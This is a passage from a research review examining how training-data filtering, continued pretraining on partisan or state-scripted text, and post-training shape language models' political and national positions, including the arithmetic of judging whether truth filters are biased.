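Finally, the team should test every model before and after identical post-training. People use the post-trained version, and post-training may erase a difference between two base models.

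No published experiment on a political or historical dispute appears to meet all these conditions. Tilde couldn't afford to train its model twice, but cost is a weaker reason not to run the experiment with small models, which developers routinely train to choose thresholds or compare kinds of synthetic text. Hugging Face used much of the right design when it compared models trained with and without the FineWeb-Edu filter. The filter changed which kinds of text the model predicted well, but nobody tested the two models' positions. A developer with such a pair could ask both models political questions at little extra cost.

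### Models trained on old text

Researchers who work with historical text have built families of models that differ mainly in the date filter applied to their training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish writing from before 1918, lists several. TiMaGPT consists of twelve small English models trained from scratch on Wikipedia revisions and news, each with a different cut-off year between 2011 and 2022. The larger Ranke-4B models have cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

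A drastic enough selection of training data clearly shapes a model's outlook. The classical Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, some of which are offensive today. Telling a current model to pretend that it lives in the past doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). This is one reason to train models like Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned only from English text published before 1930.

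However, filtering by date is much less selective than filtering with a quality classifier. If a model with a 1913 cut-off defended colonial rule more often than one with a 1946 cut-off, the cause could be the opinions in the newer text, the two world wars it describes, or the change in vocabulary. Removing one side of a current dispute would leave most of the model's other knowledge in place, and the effect could be far smaller.

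The historical models also show how post-training can spoil the comparison. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on text from before 1913, then had to teach it to follow instructions. Ordinary example conversations could have leaked modern knowledge into the model, so they limited the answers to vocabulary from historical documents. A team studying a political filter would face a similar problem, because opinions in the example conversations could hide a difference between two base models.

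### Further training on partisan text

Researchers can train an existing model further on added text, a method called continued pretraining, instead of training one from scratch. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment of this kind, on two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The researchers assembled six collections of similar size, one each of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites, and the same three from Reddit. They removed posts that a classifier considered hateful, so that any change would come from ordinary partisan writing.

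The effect was measured with the political compass test, a popular online questionnaire with 62 statements. It gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Negative scores are liberal on the social scale and left-wing on the economic scale. The models' scores generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. In the most striking case, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

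Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and news text by 0.64, on a 20-point scale. More partisan text and more passes through it did not push the model to the extremes. Feng and colleagues concluded that a model's existing leaning is hard to alter, though they suspected that the small size of the added collections was partly why.

The training also changed how RoBERTa judged facts. Feng and colleagues taught the partisan versions to detect misinformation using statements rated by PolitiFact. The versions trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning sources and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and the versions trained on right-leaning text did the reverse. For example, both right-leaning versions accepted a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime, while both left-leaning versions accepted a false claim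 by Bernie Sanders about water bills in Flint. Overall accuracy stayed between 86% and 89% for every version, so it barely revealed the problem. A developer who used such a model to label pages could pass its leaning on to the next corpus.

The experiment is good evidence that partisan text can move a model, but weaker evidence about the effect of filters. It trained a finished model on one side's text, whereas a filter removes text before training starts. The political compass is also a weak measure. Critics say that its statements are vague and that it has a libertarian tilt. Its topics are also mostly Western. Later researchers found that a model's answers to such questionnaires can change with the order of "agree" and "disagree" in the prompt.

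### Left and right in the corpora

If filtering gave models a political leaning, more heavily filtered corpora should lean further. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data for checking this. In the current version, Ceron and colleagues drew random samples from six collections used to train open models, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two mid-sized models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

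| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Main pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
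| Olmo 3 preference data | Later post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, although more than nine in ten documents are neutral. The left-to-right ratio doesn't rise with filtering. Dolmino 3 is smaller and more heavily filtered than Dolma 3, and its ratio is slightly lower. Of the four pretraining corpora, RefinedWeb and The Pile have the highest ratios, and Ceron and colleagues describe them as the least curated. The example conversations have by far the largest imbalance.

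These figures count against the idea that quality filtering creates the imbalance, but they don't rule it out. Even Dolma 3 contains only about one crawled page in eighty, so the comparison is between a filtered corpus and a more filtered one. The collections also draw on different sources, so the filter isn't the only thing that varies. And the pattern reverses in OLMo 2, the previous generation of the same model, where the ratio was about 2.8 in the broad corpus and 3.1 in the more filtered one. A modest effect whose direction depends on the filter fits this evidence better than a general rule does. Classifying both the pages a filter rejected and the pages it kept would measure that effect directly.

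The leftward imbalance in the example conversations needs a separate explanation. Only 2.6% of those sampled lean either way, 3,289 to the left and 523 to the right, so a fairly small group could produce the whole imbalance. The keywords that the researchers extracted from political documents in this collection include "stereotypes", "inclusive", "respectful" and "harmful". Some of the left-leaning documents may therefore show an assistant declining to write something demeaning about a group. A developer could have added such conversations for safety, with no party in mind.

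### How far to trust the ratios

The classifier makes mistakes, and some of them affect one side more. On a set of American news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If it missed documents at the same rates in Dolma 3, the true ratio would be

1.77 × 0.75 / 0.59 = 2.25

Its rates were closer on documents from a pretraining corpus, at 89% and 81%, and the same correction gives 1.94. Both corrections increase the imbalance.

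Neutral pages wrongly labelled as political could matter more, because there are so many neutral pages. The classifier gave a political label to 6% of Dolma 3. If it mislabelled 2% of the neutral pages, nearly a third of that 6% would be mistakes. Labelling these pages mostly as left could make balanced data look imbalanced, while splitting them evenly between left and right would make a real imbalance look smaller. In the news test, false labels were split roughly evenly, which is reassuring, though news articles are a small part of the web.

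The classifier's instructions may also favour one side. They list "death tax" as right-leaning language and "estate tax" as left-leaning. Since "estate tax" is the ordinary legal name in the United States, the classifier could score a neutral guide to inheritance further left than it should.

Ceron and colleagues checked their result by matching political documents to American news outlets. Of the matched documents in Dolma 3, 84.6% came from left-leaning outlets. However, the list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so 79% of the listed outlets leaned left. The check therefore supports the classifier less than the high percentage suggests.

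None of these figures shows what the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents should be. An equal number of each would not reproduce the views of any particular population, and Ceron and colleagues don't recommend it as a remedy.

### Comparing the data with the answers

The same researchers then asked whether models take the positions most common in their training data. They used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. Each statement had six versions, including paraphrases and reversals. They combined each version with twelve sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. These variations come close to the many wordings that the ideal experiment requires.

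They grouped the statements into eight policy issues and scored each model from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support. For the data, another model classified documents as supporting or opposing each policy, and the score was

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In RefinedWeb, 2,044 documents supported liberal social policies such as minority rights and 641 opposed them. The difference divided by the total is 0.52. For immigration, 234 documents supported restrictions and 280 opposed them, which gives −0.09.

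Across the eight issues, the correlation between data scores and model scores averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with its data, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For Olmo 3, it was 0.92 in the base model and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Positions kept the same direction throughout but were usually stronger after post-training. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

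A correlation over eight issues is imprecise, however carefully the researchers measured each one. For Falcon 2, the estimated correlation is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98.

Testing more issues might not solve another problem, which is that the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Falcon 2's positions would therefore probably match Olmo 3's corpus almost as well as its own. If the correlation can't show which corpus a model learned from, it can't show the effect of a filter either. Ceron and colleagues accept that their results don't show that changing the data would change the model.

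### Training on news scripted by the Chinese state

The strongest causal evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), whose comparison of ChatGPT's answers in English and Chinese came up earlier in connection with government influence. Its six linked studies traced text controlled by the Chinese state from web archives to commercial chatbots.

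The researchers started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 199,000 more from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. In the first study, they searched CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, and found similar passages in 3.1 million Chinese documents. That was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

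Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites, where people had apparently copied the text or its wording. A block list of state outlets would therefore have missed most of the matching documents.

The second study tested whether commercial models had learned from this material. When given the first half of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state-coordinated text, GPT and Claude models produced a near-exact second half 3 to 10% of the time. They completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages no more often. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, but a model is unlikely to reproduce such distinctive phrases by chance.

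For the third study, the researchers trained models themselves, starting with Meta's Llama 2 13B because it had learned from very little Chinese text. They continued pretraining separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web pages, then gave all the copies the same post-training in English. They asked 144 questions about China and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a copy without the added Chinese text.

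If the added text had no effect, the new copy would give the more favourable answer in about half of these comparisons. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, it did so almost 80% of the time in Chinese. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the copy without the added text and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

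Part of the effect came from training on Chinese text, since all three kinds made the answers more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on similar subjects, so the government's wording mattered as well as the topic. The effect was also strong when the researchers asked questions in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and weaker in languages with different scripts.

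The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. The conditions also made a large effect more likely than in ordinary pretraining. Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese text to dilute the new articles, and the articles came last, when text tends to have a stronger effect. A commercial model is trained on similar articles mixed in with billions of other pages. Waight and colleagues present the study as showing a plausible mechanism, and they don't know how closely their setup resembles commercial training.

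They repeated this experiment in full on a newer model, Llama 3.1. They also varied the training method, used post-training examples in Chinese and tried a different measure of favourability. They repeated the studies of memorised phrases and commercial chatbots on the newest models available at publication and again found the same results.

### From China to other countries

The remaining three studies looked for the same pattern in commercial chatbots. In the fourth, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English, without knowing which language had been used for each. They rated the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose it 53% of the time, close to chance. The gap was larger in bigger models. When a model judged the answers instead, it chose the one from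 the Chinese prompt 73% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o.

The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones that people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The result was similar, so the pattern doesn't depend on using questions the researchers wrote.

In the sixth, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, chatbots described the government more favourably in the national language than in English. Where it was freest, the answers differed little or leaned slightly the other way. This comparison alone couldn't establish a cause, because countries with less press freedom differ in many other respects. The pattern did not extend to questions about the United States and China, which rules out the explanation that some languages simply produce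 more favourable answers.

Together, the studies are good evidence that state-controlled text influences chatbots. The link to pretraining is best supported for the Llama models, because the researchers controlled their training. Commercial models' answers might also differ between languages because companies post-train them less thoroughly in some languages than in others.

### Base models and their chat versions

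*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), published the same month, attributes national bias to a different source. It compares base models from seven companies, three Western and four Chinese, with the post-trained versions the same companies released. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. One side blames a navigation error, and the other calls the flight deliberate. The researchers filled in the names of different countries, swapped their roles and order, and asked models two questions: which country had acted more justifiably, and which less. If a model named the same country both times, it was probably responding to the wording. The main results come from the 31 scenarios where models usually named different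 countries.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. In English, its base model was close to neutral on China, with odds of about 0.9 to 1 in China's favour, while the chat version's odds were about 18 to 1. An instruction to be neutral reduced but didn't remove this preference. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model towards the side associated with its maker, which for the Western companies meant away from China. Seven coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Qwen was the only Chinese chat model that ended up clearly favourable to China.

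The measured preference also depends on how the model answers. When Bladon and Bent let the chat models explain their reasoning before choosing, Qwen chose China about as often as the other country, although its probabilities still favoured China. A person reading its answers might not have noticed the strong preference that appeared in the first test.

The title of Bladon and Bent's paper claims more than this evidence supports. They acknowledge that a base model may have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out. Mistral's base model put less than 0.1% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so we can learn very little from its result. Bladon and Bent also left out the subjects on which Chinese models would probably differ most, including Taiwan, Tiananmen and the origin of COVID-19, because their scenarios had to work with any two countries.

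### A test that suits base models

Researchers can avoid the questionnaire problem by measuring how well a model predicts real political writing. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) uses perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next in the text. The method works the same way on base models and chat models because neither has to answer a question.

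The study tested five pairs of models on party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages, matching the parties' texts for length. In ten languages with comparable party families, it ranked the families from 0 for the worst predicted to 4 for the best, so equal treatment would give each an average of 2. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3 in every model, and nationalist and radical-right parties between 0.4 and 0.8. Conservatives also scored above 2, so the pattern favours established parties more than it favours the left.

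Perplexity hardly depended on post-training. Across parties, the scores of a base model and its chat version had a correlation of 0.99. Lerner and Yvon conclude that this kind of unfairness comes from pretraining.

A model can predict a party's speeches badly without opposing the party, because the party's speakers may use rarer words or its texts may be scarcer on the web. The measure is still useful for judging filters because it works on the small trial models that developers already train. A team could compare how well two of these models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, predict matched pairs on the minimum wage. If the filtered model were worse at predicting only one side, the filter would have changed what the model learned about the dispute, even if the model was too small to answer questions about it.

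### Positions of finished chatbots

Tests of finished chatbots show what users encounter but not which stage of training produced it. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots on disputed history. They collected 109 events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, from the First Opium War to the Korean War, and gave each chatbot a neutral description of each event and two national viewpoints on it. The chatbot could choose either viewpoint, reject both or call both equally correct.

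GPT-4o-mini chose the American viewpoint 81% of the time against China's and 76% against the Soviet Union's. Its American origin can't be the whole explanation, because GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, also favored the American viewpoint, choosing it 71% of the time against China's and 64% against the Soviet Union's. Llama 4 Maverick, which is also American, often called both sides equally correct. The percentages come from few events, with only 14 between the United States and China, which each model judged three times.

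One country's account may be better supported in some of the disputes, so preferring it isn't necessarily an error. The researchers tested this possibility only indirectly, by attaching each viewpoint to the wrong country. GPT-4o-mini never rejected both viewpoints in the original test on American and Chinese events, but it rejected both 43% of the time when the countries were swapped. Naming the countries correctly also reduced GigaChat's preference for the American side over China's from 71% to 14%, and the model then mostly called the two equal.

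The larger Qwen 2.5 model in this study chose the American viewpoint slightly more often than the Chinese one, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 model that Bladon and Bent tested strongly favoured China. The results don't contradict each other, because the models differ in size and the tests in design, but nobody could predict one from the other. A single test is therefore a poor basis for calling a model biased or neutral.

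*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked 7,434 people to judge chatbots' answers to 200 prompts, which were based on what Reddit users had written. An answer counts as neutral if liberals and conservatives approve of it to a similar degree. On average, liberals approved more than conservatives did of every model's answers except Grok's. Grok's answers got more approval from liberals on some issues and from conservatives on others, and most models got more approval from conservatives on a few issues. The test measures acceptance rather than accuracy, since people on both sides may approve of a mistaken answer.

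American political categories don't always fit other countries. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots before Sweden's 2026 election and found that their answers tended towards the positions of the Social Democrats, the country's largest party. This is consistent with the finding that models predict social-democratic texts best, but it might equally reflect how much people write about a large party.

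### How all the results can be true

The studies measured different things, so their results are compatible even though they seem to disagree about whether pretraining or post-training gives a model its positions. Waight and colleagues kept post-training the same and changed the training text that came before it, which showed that this text can move a model's answers. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training and showed that this stage can move answers too.

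A base model can continue text by many kinds of author, such as a Chinese official's speech or a dissident's reply, depending on how the document begins. When it is given little context and has to choose between two countries, those differing views may roughly cancel out. Post-training then teaches it to answer as one assistant, which may take one side far more consistently.

Post-training could therefore magnify a slight lean from pretraining. If a base model supports a policy 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and post-training raises those odds to the fifth power, the model will then support the policy 88% of the time. A researcher who tests only for strong positions will find that they first appear in post-training, even though their direction can be traced to pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's positions kept their direction through post-training and mostly grew stronger.

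Magnification can't explain the change in Qwen, however. Its base model chose China about 46% of the time, a very slight lean against it. The same calculation would have lowered that to 32%, but the chat version chose China about 95% of the time. On this test at least, post-training must have added a preference or brought out one that didn't show in the base model's answers.

Some preferences also last longer than others. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed Olmo 3 through each stage of training with 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice. The model kept answering "monarch" when asked for a random popular butterfly, for example, even when the question was changed to which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. The researchers call a preference deep if it survives such changes and shallow if it depends on the wording.

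| Stage of Olmo 3 | Requests with a deep preference | Requests with a shallow preference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most deep preferences were already present in the base model, and post-training added mainly shallow ones. Deep preferences were also harder to remove by further training. These results concern butterflies, and political positions may behave differently. But if political positions follow the same pattern, a test with one wording will exaggerate the role of post-training, which is another reason to ask each question in many ways.

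A model's positions can also vary with the language of the question. Walker and Timoneda (2024), in *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models*, found that GPT-3.5's answers on sensitive subjects differed between languages in line with the attitudes of their speakers. GPT-4 was more liberal overall, but still differed between languages. They attributed the differences between languages to training data and the overall liberal shift to OpenAI's later adjustments. This is an inference, because OpenAI's methods are secret, but it fits the idea that post-training can change a model's average position without erasing what it learned from each language's text.

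To separate the effect of filtering from that of post-training, researchers would need to vary both. They could train small base models on text selected with and without a disputed filter, then give copies of each model two different kinds of post-training. If the gap between the models' positions stayed the same under both kinds, the filter would matter regardless of later training. If the gap disappeared under one, the developer could correct the filter's effect afterwards. Olmo 3 would be a good starting point because the Allen Institute has released its data and a copy of the model from each stage of training.

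## Whether filtering for truth can be separated from filtering for viewpoint

Suppose an experiment showed that a filter had changed a model's position on the minimum wage. The developer could reply that the filter had only removed false documents, and that one side had published more of them. Critics could answer that the developer had called documents false because of their viewpoint. Who is right depends partly on whether anyone can filter for truth without also filtering for viewpoint.

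### Judging claims without seeing the side

A developer can try to separate truth from viewpoint by judging factual claims one at a time. A program would split each document into claims and hide the author, the website and the conclusion they support. Labellers would then check claims from both sides in random order. For example, a labeller would mark the false claim that New Jersey raised its minimum wage to $6.05 in 1992 as false whether an opponent had used it to make the increase look reckless or a supporter had used it to make the increase look generous.

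The team can also test its labellers by moving a claim from one side's essay to the other's. If a labeller's verdict on the claim changes, the labeller was judging the essay's side rather than the claim.

Blind judging can produce unequal results. Examiners who mark papers without seeing names may still fail more students from one school than from another, and that difference alone doesn't show that they marked unfairly.

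If all judgments about truth were really viewpoints, a developer who removes a forged decree would merely be taking a side. Critics who complain that filters remove true documents can't consistently hold this view, because their complaint relies on a distinction between true and false.

### How values enter through labels, topics and wording

Blind judging covers only one step, and the team makes other choices before and after it. In *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) argue that researchers who defer to "the science" or to fact-checkers have still chosen whom to trust. If the researchers share a political outlook, "misinformation" can come to mean claims they dislike.

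Uscinski and colleagues recommend labels that describe what someone actually measured, such as "disputed by fact-checkers". A data team could easily do this by storing "contradicts the WHO" instead of "false". But they go too far when they argue that nobody would believe an unambiguously false claim. People often believe things that a public record would disprove, such as the wrong date for a law.

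Even with an accurate label, the team still has to weigh wrongful removals against missed falsehoods.

The choice of topics can favour one side even if every verdict is correct. No team can check every claim, so it will probably start with subjects it considers dangerous. Suppose each side has published 100 false documents. Side A has 80 about taxes and 20 about vaccines, and side B has the reverse. A team that checks only vaccines and makes no mistakes will remove 20 of A's documents and 80 of B's. Even if the labellers didn't know which side each document came from, the person who chose the topic may have known which side would lose more.

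Values can also enter when someone turns a passage into a claim to check. The Associated Press found fewer than 475 potential cases of voter fraud in the six states where Donald Trump disputed the 2020 result. A labeller can therefore reject "massive voter fraud occurred" on any ordinary meaning of "massive". But "the election was unfair" might refer to fraud, voting rules or news coverage. Rewriting it as a claim about fraud makes it easy to reject, even if the writer meant something else.

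Ceron and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they labelled documents by political position. They note that a slight change can turn a neutral description of a country's tax system into an argument about its inefficiency. Two annotators read 200 documents and recorded whether each supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on restrictive financial policy.

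Truth and viewpoint are easiest to separate when a team judges a precise claim against good evidence, and much harder to separate when it decides which claims to check, how to phrase them and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### Accurate corpora and balanced corpora

A corpus can contain only true statements and still mislead. For example, 1,000 documents could all correctly report the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate, but never mention its estimate of how many people the increase would lift out of poverty. A fact-checker would find no errors, but a model trained on these documents would learn only one side's main argument.

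A second corpus might contain 1,000 other documents on the same subject, half asserting that every study of minimum wages has found job losses and half asserting that no study has. The two sides are equally represented, but every document is false because the studies disagree. A perfect truth filter would keep all of the first corpus and delete all of the second, while a test for equal numbers on each side would do the reverse.

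Selective truth can also do more harm than falsehood. In 2024, Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated how Facebook posts had affected Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but unflagged posts that encouraged doubt had about 46 times the total effect because far more people saw them. Many of these unflagged posts were news stories about rare deaths after vaccination.

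According to an article in Scientific American, researchers who study only obviously false claims avoid criticism but miss most of the problem, while those who study misleading but accurate material invite charges of bias. A data team has the same choice. A filter that removes only obvious falsehoods is easier to defend, but it leaves selective accounts in the data.

### Why unequal removal does not prove bias

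Critics often cite how many documents a filter removes from each side. Suppose sides A and B have 1,000 documents each, and 10% of A's and 30% of B's are false. The filter catches 80% of the false documents and wrongly removes 5% of the sound ones from both sides. The last column of the table shows the result if the filter instead wrongly removes 15% of B's sound documents.

| | Side A | Side B, same error rates | Side B, 15% wrongful rate |
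|---|---|---|---|
| False documents | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Sound documents | 900 | 700 | 700 |
| False documents removed | 80 | 240 | 240 |
| Sound documents removed | 45 | 35 | 105 |
| All documents removed | 125 | 275 | 345 |
| Wrongful share of removals | 36% | 13% | 30% |

With the same error rates, the filter removes more than twice as many documents from B as from A. But individual removals from A are more open to complaint, since 36% of them are wrongful, compared with 13% of those from B.

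The general formula needs three quantities. Let *f* be the share of a side's documents that are false, *c* the share of false documents that the filter catches, and *w* the share of sound documents that it wrongly removes. Then

share removed = *fc* + (1 − *f*)*w*

wrongful share of removals = (1 − *f*)*w* / (*fc* + (1 − *f*)*w*)

If *c* and *w* are the same for both sides, subtracting A's removal rate from B's gives

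gap = (B's *f* − A's *f*) × (*c* − *w*) = 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15

That is 150 documents in every 1,000. Any filter that removes false documents more often than sound ones will remove a larger share of one side's documents if a larger share of them are false, so unequal removal alone doesn't prove that the filter is biased.

In the last column, the gap is 220 documents. The difference in falsehoods accounts for 150, and the other 70 are extra wrongful removals (10% of B's 700 sound documents). This filter treats B worse, but only 30% of B's removals are wrongful, compared with 36% of A's. A critic who looked only at those percentages would conclude that the filter was biased against A.

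Equal removal doesn't prove fairness either. A filter that wrongly removed 195 of A's 900 sound documents and 35 of B's 700 would remove 275 documents in total from each side.

A developer also cannot satisfy every reasonable idea of fairness at once. If one side is wrong more often than the other, an imperfect filter with the same error rates for both will have a different share of mistaken removals for each side. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result in 2016 about the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending. The most useful comparison for detecting bias is still the one from the classifier audit, the share of each side's sound documents that the filter removes.

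The 10% and 30% figures used so far depend on somebody's labels. Suppose that only 10% of each side's documents are really false, but biased labellers also mark 200 of B's 900 sound documents as false. B then appears to have 300 false documents. A filter trained on those labels removes 80% of the 300 and 5% of the other 700, a total of 275, the same as before.

An audit using the same labels would find that the filter wrongly removed 5% of the sound documents on each side. But if the filter catches mislabelled documents as often as false ones, it has actually removed 195 of B's 900 sound documents, or 22%. Someone has to check the labels independently to tell whether one side is wrong more often or labellers wrongly mark it down more often, because these figures can't separate the two.

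### Whether one side shares more falsehoods

Researchers have tried to separate the two on social media. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

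The researchers then looked at which news sites these users had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Because critics might suspect the fact-checkers of bias, the researchers also used ratings from a politically balanced group of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the balanced group had 970 people, and the Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when only the Republicans' ratings counted.

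This is strong evidence against the idea that left-leaning raters caused the difference. The balanced raters also applied a different standard from some institutions that conservatives distrust. They gave the *Daily Mail* a fairly high rating, although Wikipedia's editors had deprecated it. They gave their lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News.

The study doesn't establish why Twitter suspended anyone. In January 2021 the company removed more than 70,000 accounts for promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory, and some of the suspensions in the study may have been part of that purge. The researchers accept that Twitter could also have been biased, but they conclude that unequal suspensions aren't enough to prove bias, which the arithmetic also shows. They found similar differences in sharing in seven other datasets, some from outside the United States.

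According to the Bloomberg columnist Flam, the *New York Post* accused the researchers of inventing "fake science" to justify censorship. But other researchers cited the paper to the Federal Trade Commission when the agency asked about censorship by technology companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Scientists respond to FTC inquiry into tech censorship*.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, accepted the main result but questioned how far it extends. Trump's supporters had an obvious motive to share false claims about a stolen election in 2020, and the magazine thought Democrats had probably shared more dubious explanations of their defeat in 2016. The researchers warned that the pattern might differ at other times, and that people who post about politics don't represent everyone who shares their views.

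A more basic weakness is that the study rated whole sites, so it counted an accurate story on a low-rated site as low-quality. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) instead examined individual posts, using X's Community Notes. They treated a post as misleading if a note on it had received the required support from people with different viewpoints.

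Users proposed 218,382 notes between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% of them on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes that raters found helpful, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. The difference was not due to Republicans posting more, since Democrats had written more of the posts in a separate random sample.

The gap also widened when notes had to win agreement across viewpoints, because notes on Republicans' posts passed 10.4% of the time and notes on Democrats' posts only 6.8%. If Democratic users had simply been proposing unfair notes, that requirement should have narrowed the gap. Some doubt remains, because volunteers choose which posts to examine, so a false post that nobody notices doesn't count. The ratio also fell to 1.7 when Renault and colleagues used only one of their methods for guessing a user's party.

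The variation between subjects may be the most useful result for a data team. Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts about health but 64% of those about the economy, so a team shouldn't assume that *f* is the same for a political side across a whole corpus. It also can't take the value from social media, because neither study measured the web pages that developers filter.

### Models trained to prefer true statements

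A model that learns to recognise truth might also learn a political preference. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this using reward models, which score answers. Developers use these scores in post-training to teach a language model which answers to give.

The researchers trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: general knowledge from Wikipedia, school science, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts generated by other models. They started from three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, and trained each of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size five times.

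They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, but which leaning scored higher depended on the topic. The table shows the sum of two estimated effects, the general effect of a statement's leaning and the extra effect for its topic. The scale of the scores is arbitrary, so only the direction and relative size matter.

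| Topic | Right-leaning score minus left-leaning score |
|---|---|
| Death penalty | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.23 |

Fulay and colleagues checked whether political content in the truth datasets had caused the preference. Such content made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They had removed it before training the models that produced the main result, so it can't have caused the preference.

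The researchers also checked whether the reward models had learned to respond to writing style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model might give both lower scores. They tested this by training a much simpler program that uses only single words and sequences of two or three words. It showed a similar political preference on the facts written by models, so style may explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its preferences were not clearly related to those of the reward models.

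The preference may have existed before the truth training. All 12 combinations started from Pythia, whose corpus contains about two and a half left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, according to Ceron and colleagues. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) later showed that reward models keep values from their base models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

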